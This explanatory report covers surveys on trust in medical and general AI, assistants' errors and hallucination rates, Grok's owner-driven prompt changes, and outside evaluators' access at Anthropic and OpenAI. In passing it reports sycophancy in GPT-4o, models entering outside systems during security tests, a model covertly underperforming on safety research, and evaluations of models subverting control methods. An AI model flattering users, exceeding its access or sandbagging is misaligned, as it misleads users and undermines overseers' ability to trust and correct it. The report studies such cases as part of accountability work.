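Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a medical facility photographs the rash, and an AI system gives an initial diagnosis. In this conjoint experiment, each participant saw six pairs of visits, picked one from each pair and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their plan before collecting the data, and ran it in the winter of 2024–25.

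| Feature of the visit | Increase in the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner (GP) | 0.325 |
| AI about as good as a specialist, not worse than a GP | 0.248 |
| AI about as good as a GP, not worse than a GP | 0.191 |
| A clinician is present | 0.184 |
| AI trained on data that represent the US population, compared with no information | 0.119 |
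| The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the AI | 0.111 |
| The Mayo Clinic, a prestigious hospital group, has certified it | 0.111 |
| The local hospital has certified it | 0.078 |

Trust ratings followed much the same pattern. Wighton (2026) reports in *Medical AI* that an AI better than a specialist scored 0.68 points higher on the five-point trust scale than one worse than a GP.

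Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but this depends on how well the AI already performs. If it is already as good as a GP, making it better than a specialist adds 0.134, which is less than a clinician's presence adds. Making it only as good as a specialist adds 0.057, about half as much as FDA approval. Few hospitals would knowingly use an AI that is worse than a GP, so these smaller improvements are probably the ones they face.

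Participants also read the AI's performance stated as fact, while a real patient would have to trust whoever measured it. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that performance and governance are not independent in practice, because regulators and hospitals check performance.

Local certification had the smallest effect, although it is the check that can show whether a system works on the hospital's own patients. Job seekers in the hiring study also gave the least weight to an independent audit. When an AI's training data was undisclosed, people seemed to assume the worst. They rated it about the same as one trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients, and clearly preferred one trained on representative data.

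A clinician's presence and GP-level performance affected choice almost equally, but GP-level performance increased trust in the diagnosis more. Some participants presumably wanted a clinician there for comfort as much as for accuracy. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the clinician a good check on the AI, and Bracic and colleagues warn that clinicians have a limited ability to oversee such systems.

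Official approval mattered more in a smaller experiment. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) had 340 US patients compare labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Mentioning regulatory approval raised the probability that patients would trust a device by 19.3 percentage points. High rather than low performance raised it by 16.6 points, and oversight by a healthcare provider by 15.5. These estimates are too close to rank. Approval had the fourth-largest effect on which device patients would rather use, at 13.3 points.

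The patients cared much less about the work behind such approvals. Validating a device externally rather than internally, which bears on how well it works for different kinds of patients, added only 2.8 points to trust. Whether the maker audited the device proactively or only after problems arose made no detectable difference. In this sample, 78% of patients had at least a bachelor's degree. Approval added 25 points among those who were good at reading health information but only 14 among those who weren't, even though a seal of approval should spare people from having to understand the evidence.

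A second opinion on advice is roughly equivalent to an appeal. In a second part of the study, patients rated one label at a time. They agreed that they would trust the device's results in 71% of the ratings and that they would seek a second opinion in 63%, so many evidently meant to do both.

### When performance hardly matters

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) found what looks like the opposite. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore graded short descriptions of AI companies that varied in five ways. A company with the worst version of all five scored about 2.9 points. Explaining fully how its technology works, instead of not at all, added 1.8 points. Envisioning its technology's benefits for society and taking customers' feedback into account together added 1.5. Following international standards instead of its own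 added 0.6, and the best technical performance added only 0.14.

Performance meant different things in the two experiments. In Singapore, even the worst companies made technology that worked in standard settings, and the best made technology that also worked in a variety of complex ones. In the medical experiment, the worst AI was worse than a GP, and the largest single gain came from raising it to a GP's level. Both results fit a pattern in which people first want a system to be good enough and then care more about how the people behind it behave.

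The questions also differed. Someone choosing a medical visit for their own rash wants the right diagnosis, while someone rating a company is likely to think about its motives. Openness could therefore improve a developer's reputation even if people still choose an assistant for its accuracy.

Taking feedback added about 0.8 points by itself, roughly six times as much as the best technical performance. It was the closest thing in the study to contestability, but the descriptions didn't mention whether feedback led a company to correct anything, or whether anyone could understand the explanations. Prissé and colleagues infer that explaining the technology publicly is enough to give people confidence. If so, a company could earn trust with a technical document that no outsider checks.

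### Citations that few people check

Citations let readers check an answer, so they are a sign that its source is willing to be held to account. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, an AAAI 2025 paper, Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested how citations affect trust, including when they are irrelevant. In March 2024, 303 people each put ten questions of their own to ChatGPT through the researchers' website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links the researchers had taken at random from other people's questions.

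ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers' software then searched the web for pages that matched it, so even the relevant links were not the sources of the answers.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants checked the links on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over a link to see the web address, so participants may have read the linked pages even less often.

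When participants checked random links, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be chance. The benefit of an irrelevant citation seems to disappear once someone looks at it. But participants chose which links to check, and the answers they checked got lower ratings in general. Ding and colleagues think this is because people check when they already have doubts. The experiment can't separate the effect of doubt from the effect of seeing an irrelevant link.

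A 10% checking rate would be quite good for a published article, because if 1,000 people read it, somebody will almost certainly find a bogus footnote and can warn the others. But if 1,000 people each get a private answer with its own bogus link, about 900 of the links go unchecked, and the people who check the rest can't easily warn anyone. Someone therefore needs to systematically check a sample of the citations in private chats.

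People say they care where information comes from. In the AP-NORC poll, 71% said an explanation of how information was gathered is very or extremely important to whether they consider it factual, while only 21% said the same about agreeing with the information. The mere presence of a citation may be enough to satisfy them.

### Trust in answers, companies and regulators

In surveys, "trust in AI" can mean trust in its answers, in the companies that make it, or in the governments that regulate it, and the results differ among the three.

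YouGov (2026) found in February that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount, while 58% trusted it little or not at all. In a March Quinnipiac University poll reported by AI Directory (2026), 21% of respondents trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, 49% some of the time and 27% hardly ever. Trust also varies by product. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered six countries, found that 29% of people trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Gemini, though some of that difference probably reflects how many people had used each one.

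In February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), 8% had at least quite a bit of confidence in companies and 5% had that much in the government.

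Confidence in regulation also depends on who is in power. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Over that period, the share of Republicans without confidence in the government's regulation of AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats without it rose from 54% to 74%. Opinions of the US Supreme Court split similarly after *Dobbs*. A government seal of approval may therefore reassure different people after an election, even if the checks behind it stay the same.

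Outside the United States, people may trust AI chatbots considerably more than the companies that make them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which drew on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, 55% trusted AI chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, respondents were asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests and whether companies do what is right. A company could fail the second test while its chatbot passed the first.

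If people do trust chatbots more than their developers, it is probably because they see a chatbot's answers every day but know its developer mainly from the news. Their position is also precarious, because the developer can change the chatbot at any time.

### Distrust and daily use

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 (though the question changed slightly), and that 24% used them daily. One in five had used a chatbot for medical advice. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Price, 2026) quotes a Gallup survey in which the share of Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, while trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell. Gallup (2026) found that young adults had cooled toward AI especially sharply. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) also describes trust falling as use rises.

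In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans used AI for research and only 21% trusted its information most of the time. So at least 30% used AI for research without trusting its information most of the time.

People can use an assistant they don't trust. They might use it to find leads and then check them, or use it only where mistakes would do little harm. People also use AI without choosing to, since 60% of US adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Use is therefore a poor measure of trust, and a developer can't treat user growth as evidence that people think its assistant deserves trust.

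Saying they distrust AI may not protect people much, either. If most people find AI's answers hard to verify and look at one citation in ten, many of those who say they distrust AI probably rely on it without checking. This is a guess, because the polls and the citation experiment involved different people, and participants in the experiment had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. A better test would give people both right and wrong advice on something that matters to them and count how often they followed each.

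### Whether trust in institutions carries over to AI

Researchers often expect people who trust institutions to also trust AI. If they are right, countries with respected governments and courts should find it easier to introduce AI. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) tested part of this idea in *Conditional Values*, using World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and 57% of those who chose either answer said good.

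The best predictor of a favourable view of AI was a belief that science and technology make the world better. The researchers' statistical model correctly distinguished a randomly chosen supporter of AI from a randomly chosen critic 77% of the time, and 75% without the question about that belief. Confidence in institutions had no consistent effect. Trust in other people and in social media was associated with a favourable view of AI. But after controlling for the other factors, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots did could be associated with an unfavourable view.

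Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into eleven groups by their values, without using their opinions of AI. In the group that stood out for trusting institutions, 56% thought AI was good for humanity, slightly below average. The most favourable group, at 62%, had relatively weak confidence in institutions. But these differences were small, and nearly all the variation in opinion was within the groups.

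The expectation does have some support in two of the study's three clusters of countries, which together contain 20 of the 24. In those clusters, people who thought their institutions were competent and honest tended to view AI more favourably, after adjusting for their other values.

Flanders and Nungsari suggest that some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it, and others because they distrust officials and hope AI will replace them. The survey didn't ask about either motive. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, which hints at the second motive. That figure comes from a question about whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf, so some of those who said yes may have been expressing a low opinion of politicians.

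Thinking that AI is good for humanity is also different from trusting it. Someone may rely on an assistant every day and still expect AI to destroy jobs. The study is therefore better evidence about people's general attitudes to AI than about whether they believe what an assistant tells them.

Developers have a reason to find out which institutions their users trust before seeking an endorsement from one. In Gallup's June 2026 poll, 28% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the medical system, 20% in large technology companies and 9% in Congress. In the medical experiment, patients valued the Mayo Clinic's certificate as much as the FDA's approval. For users who distrust the government, certification by a respected private organization might work at least as well as government approval, provided that the developer doesn't control the certifier.

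## How deployed assistants behave as sources of information

About one in five people in Britain now use AI to get news, according to an Ofcom survey covered in Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026). Assistants are doing part of a broadcaster's job, so it seems fair to judge them by the same standards. A good broadcaster gets its facts right, admits what it doesn't know, doesn't let its owner influence its reporting, and corrects its mistakes.

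### Errors in news answers

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, working in 14 languages. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union produced with the BBC, reports that journalists at the broadcasters found at least one significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers they marked. The most common fault was sourcing, which was seriously wrong in 31% of answers, for example because the cited page didn't support the claim. Serious accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, and 14% left out important context (an answer could have several faults).

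The 45% would be about 34% without Gemini, which had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of bad sourcing. An answer with the right facts and a useless link could also count towards the 45%, so it is not a rate of false answers. The journalists work for organisations that compete with assistants for audiences, and nobody marked the broadcasters' own stories by the same criteria. Those stories would presumably have done better, but not perfectly.

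Some of the faults were still serious. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as news, altered the quotation, and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this material.

Assistants did worst where the facts were still changing. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An editor who can't confirm a death toll can tell the audience so, but the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC test.

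Among the answers that the BBC marked, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests. The models behind those answers are now long out of date, and more recent tests are more favourable. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions about foreign propaganda and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Unlike the EBU study, this test compares chatbots with search engines, which people who give up on chatbots will probably use instead.

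The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions for its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the misinformation central to the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated rules or figures as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. These faults are more serious than a bad link because people act on what they read about their entitlements.

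### Guessing when they don't know

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its current test has 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without searching the web (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. The questions are hard enough that usually only an expert would know the answer. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. An AI grader then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

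The company's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partially correct answers and questions the model declined. It leaves out every question the model got right.

In November 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rate is a share of the questions a model does not get right, not of all its answers. If a model with a rate of 59% gets 65 of 100 questions right, it gives wrong answers to about 21 of the other 35.

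Out of 100 questions, Argon got 48 right and about 2 wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 50. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, slightly ahead of Argon's 46. Together with its 50% rate, that score implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones. But the net score gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the good of a right one. If wrong answers count double, Argon scores 44 and Opus 5.5 about 31.

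Twice the harm seems a low estimate for advice on benefits or medicines, so Argon's behavior is closer to what people expect of a public source. Opus 5.5 may be more useful for a user who can check every answer.

Models have improved a great deal since Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, when only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones and GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon now has a net score of 54, although Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy. The scores don't directly show how reliable assistants are in everyday use, because most assistants can search the web, which should help them, and few users tell an assistant to decline when it is unsure.

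### Grok and its owner

The clearest case of an owner influencing an assistant is Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X. On 14 May 2025 someone changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the change unauthorised and against company policy in a statement that IT-Online reproduced. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

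xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. These are sensible precautions against a rogue employee, but they do nothing to restrain an owner, who can authorise any change he likes.

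The July changes were authorised. A new prompt instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased (Fortune, 2025). In another case, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

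To test whether this was part of a pattern, The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again.

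The way Grok's answers changed should worry users. One man could have them rewritten overnight, and he did so because he disagreed with one of them. The answers depended on him much as Scotland's temporary judges depended on a minister for their jobs. The move to the right isn't proof of bias, since the earlier answers may have leaned left.

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders check what xAI had done, but it didn't prevent the interference and showed only some of what shapes an answer. In July 2025 the programmer Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and it first searched X for Musk's posts on the subject (Willison, *Grok*, 2025). Grok's system prompt contained no instruction to do this, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

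xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but, knowing that xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk might have said. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this and said that a fix to the model itself was coming. Someone who had studied the published prompt would have had no way to predict the problem.

### Tests of political even-handedness

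Developers also publish their own tests of political slant. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic gave several models pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and had a Claude model grade whether each model handled both equally well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96% and GPT-5 89%. Two rivals scored higher than Anthropic's own model, which makes the result more believable, though Anthropic chose the method and the grader.

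OpenAI estimated in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones.

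Outside researchers have reported less favorable results, though they tested earlier models from the same developers. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants thought nearly all the models leaned left, and that OpenAI's leaned the most. People may call an answer biased because they dislike it, so perceived slant may differ from actual slant. But Democrats also saw a left-wing slant on many of the questions, which is harder to explain by dislike.

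These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because a model can argue equally well for both sides when users ask it to and still lean to one side when they ask a direct question. Grok 4's high score illustrates a limit of such tests, which can show that a model helps both sides equally but not that its answers are independent of its owner.

### Changes without notice

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company admitted some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

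Users' approval therefore helped mislead OpenAI, since people rarely complain about an answer that pleases them. OpenAI did respond quickly, explain itself in some detail, and promise to tell users about future updates, including subtle ones.

Developers now announce major new models prominently, but a user who relies on an assistant also needs to know what has become worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better professional work, coding and computer use at a lower cost. Artificial Analysis, however, found that in one test of answers to coding questions, GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 59%, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier.

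Even that comparison can mislead, because the rate can rise when users see no more errors. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and answers 20 of the other 40 wrongly, its rate is 50%. If its successor gets 66 right and also answers 20 wrongly, its rate is 59%. A useful notice would give both the number of correct answers and the rate. Smaller changes may come with no notice, like those Vasilyev detected only by asking the same questions for 30 days.

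### What developers report about themselves

Developers sometimes publicly report their own serious failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so.

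A developer's reports of its own failures are believable because it has little reason to invent embarrassing ones, but they are poor evidence of how common failures are. Suppose one developer looks hard for problems, finds ten and publishes five, while another barely looks, finds one and publishes it. Anyone who ranks the two by published failures will prefer the second, which is probably less safe and certainly knows less about its system's problems. If customers and journalists judge developers this way, they give the first one a reason to publish less.

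Economists argue that sellers should not benefit from hiding test results if buyers know that every seller has one. Buyers will assume the worst of a seller that hides its result, so the seller with the second-worst result gains by publishing, and so does everyone above it. The argument works reasonably well for a standard benchmark, where a missing score is easy to notice, but it fails for incidents because outsiders don't know whether there was anything to report.

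A statistical agency commits to a release calendar before anyone knows whether the numbers will be good, which keeps it from choosing what to publish based on the results. An AI developer usually decides what to publish after seeing the results, unless a legal reporting duty or an agreement with an outside evaluator limits its choice.

Even routine figures can be hard to rely on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own measure of the model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again by the next day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Some of the other changes favoured its rival Anthropic, so this doesn't look like simple cheating.

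But the 4.2% is hard to interpret anyway. Artificial Analysis put the same model's hallucination rate at 50%. The two tests evidently measure different things, and outsiders can't tell how they relate because OpenAI's is internal. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's technical document gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at another AI company, thought late changes to scores were normal but wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revise a score, much as official statisticians in Britain already must.

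### Correcting an answer that someone has already received

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics corrected its September and October job figures in the same release that people read for the November figure. A business that had hired staff because of the October figure got no compensation, but it could easily find out that the figure had been wrong and by how much.

A broadcaster's corrections reach fewer of the people it misled, because it doesn't know exactly who was watching and many of those viewers will miss the correction. Still, the correction is public, so other journalists can repeat it and viewers who have doubts can look it up. Ofcom can also direct a broadcaster to air a correction.

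If a developer fixes a fault in its assistant, the next person to ask gets a better answer, but the people who asked earlier usually hear nothing. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it didn't retract the advice that version had given. Suppose someone in Scotland asks about a benefit and gets the rule for England. The assistant may give the right rule the next day, but they won't see it unless they ask again. They are also unlikely to find the error by checking the source, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

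Grok's posts on X are an exception because anyone can see them. In July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler there. CBS News reported that the posts were later deleted and that xAI had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Journalists might never have learned of the same remarks if Grok had made them in a private chat. Deletion is a weak correction because it stops a false or offensive statement from spreading but doesn't tell people who already read it what was wrong.

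Some of the blame for an assistant's errors falls on the news organisations it summarises, which can't correct those errors. In BBC research that the EBU report cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Radio France can correct its own programmes, but it can't correct Gemini's answers about them or identify the people who received those answers.

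Unlike a broadcaster, the developer of an AI assistant often knows who received its answers. If it keeps its users' chat histories, it could in principle find the people who received a particular wrong answer and write to them, as a car maker writes to owners about faulty brakes. But it would have to search private conversations for an answer that the assistant had worded differently each time, and some users would object to the search more than to the error.

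## Oversight, law and appeal arrangements for AI companies

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to warn people their assistants have misled. Evaluators, trustees, regulators and courts all have some influence over how developers behave, but the amount varies widely. It depends on what they can inspect and publish, whether they can compel a change, who pays them and who can dismiss them.

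### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The first team comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. The evaluators are supposed to look at this material on the public's behalf.

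Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples of these categories. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but it can't reveal the redacted material.

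Redactions can hide much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team judged Anthropic's models to be improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published analysis of benchmark scores gives a speedup of 1.9 times. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks were give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The published evidence is therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a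 tripling, and the team's narrower judgment depends partly on evidence readers can't see. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable defence, since anyone worried about the pace of AI development shouldn't want Anthropic to publish such details. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

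METR began the assessment in August, under terms that gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information from the report. The assessment is therefore not a fair test of the terms Anthropic announced in October. Those have narrower categories for redaction, though the one for model architecture could still cover some of the same material.

METR has looked for problems at Anthropic and published them, which an evaluator that existed only to reassure the public would be unlikely to do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) then said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In another exercise, a METR staff member spent three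 weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, including Anthropic, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. The companies do give it a significant amount of free use of their models. It also depends on them for access, which is harder to replace than money because no donor can provide it.

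*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest.

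Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but the objection about authority still holds, because a promise not to veto reports doesn't guarantee future access. METR's main protection is publicity. If Anthropic expelled METR's evaluators after a critical report, journalists would notice, and the company would probably look worse than if it had never invited them. Publicity offers less protection against less visible obstruction, such as answering requests slowly.

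### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for redactions, publication delays, conflicts of interest and disputes. Each assessor works on a limited set of questions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of some of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception, and states the review's limits clearly. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance and decides whether to grant any further access they request, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its staff's access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs.

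The most important restriction is that Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about it. If that model deceived its testers and the released models didn't, the public report could describe only the released models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can act on a problem that the public never hears about, but outsiders will have no way to tell whether it has.

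Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

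That rule guards against publishing a misunderstanding as fact. It also makes problems harder for employees to expose, because the company has to confirm an employee's account unless Apollo finds other evidence. A reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim can't tell whether it was false or just embarrassing.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, looks least like an overseer. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement seems a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of its independence, but owners who might one day sell to OpenAI have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

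Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Transluce's description of its own access supports this criticism. OpenAI may expand the programme, since it and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve assign examiners to the largest banks. The examiners' position differs from that of METR's staff mainly in its legal basis.

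| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | OCC bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can inspect | Roughly what internal risk teams see | Selected models, tests and records | All of the bank's affairs, by law |
| What they can publish | Findings, with redactions in set categories | Findings on released models, with redactions | Very little, since most findings are confidential |
| Whether they can compel a change | No | No | Yes, through the regulator's orders and fines |
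| Who pays | Donors | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Banks, through compulsory fees |
| Who can remove them | Anthropic can end their access | OpenAI approves staff, and access ends after six weeks | The regulator, not the bank |

Bank regulators can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it and remove its executives. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic could release the model anyway.

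METR does have one advantage, because it can tell the public what it thinks while there is still time to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and depositors had known nothing about them. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Legal powers are of little use if the people who hold them hesitate, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to notice. (Bank regulators have a reason for secrecy that may not apply to AI, because a published warning can start a bank run.)

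Examiners also work with standard measures of a bank's capital and losses, while AI evaluators are still developing their methods. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is discussing evaluation work with Anthropic, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. A developer that can choose its evaluator might therefore favour one whose methods tend to produce favourable results. Transluce will at least describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can compare them with those of other assessments.

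Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Neither Apollo nor METR can give its own findings that influence. Inside the companies, that power belongs to executives, directors and whoever appoints the directors.

### Trustees, directors and published rules

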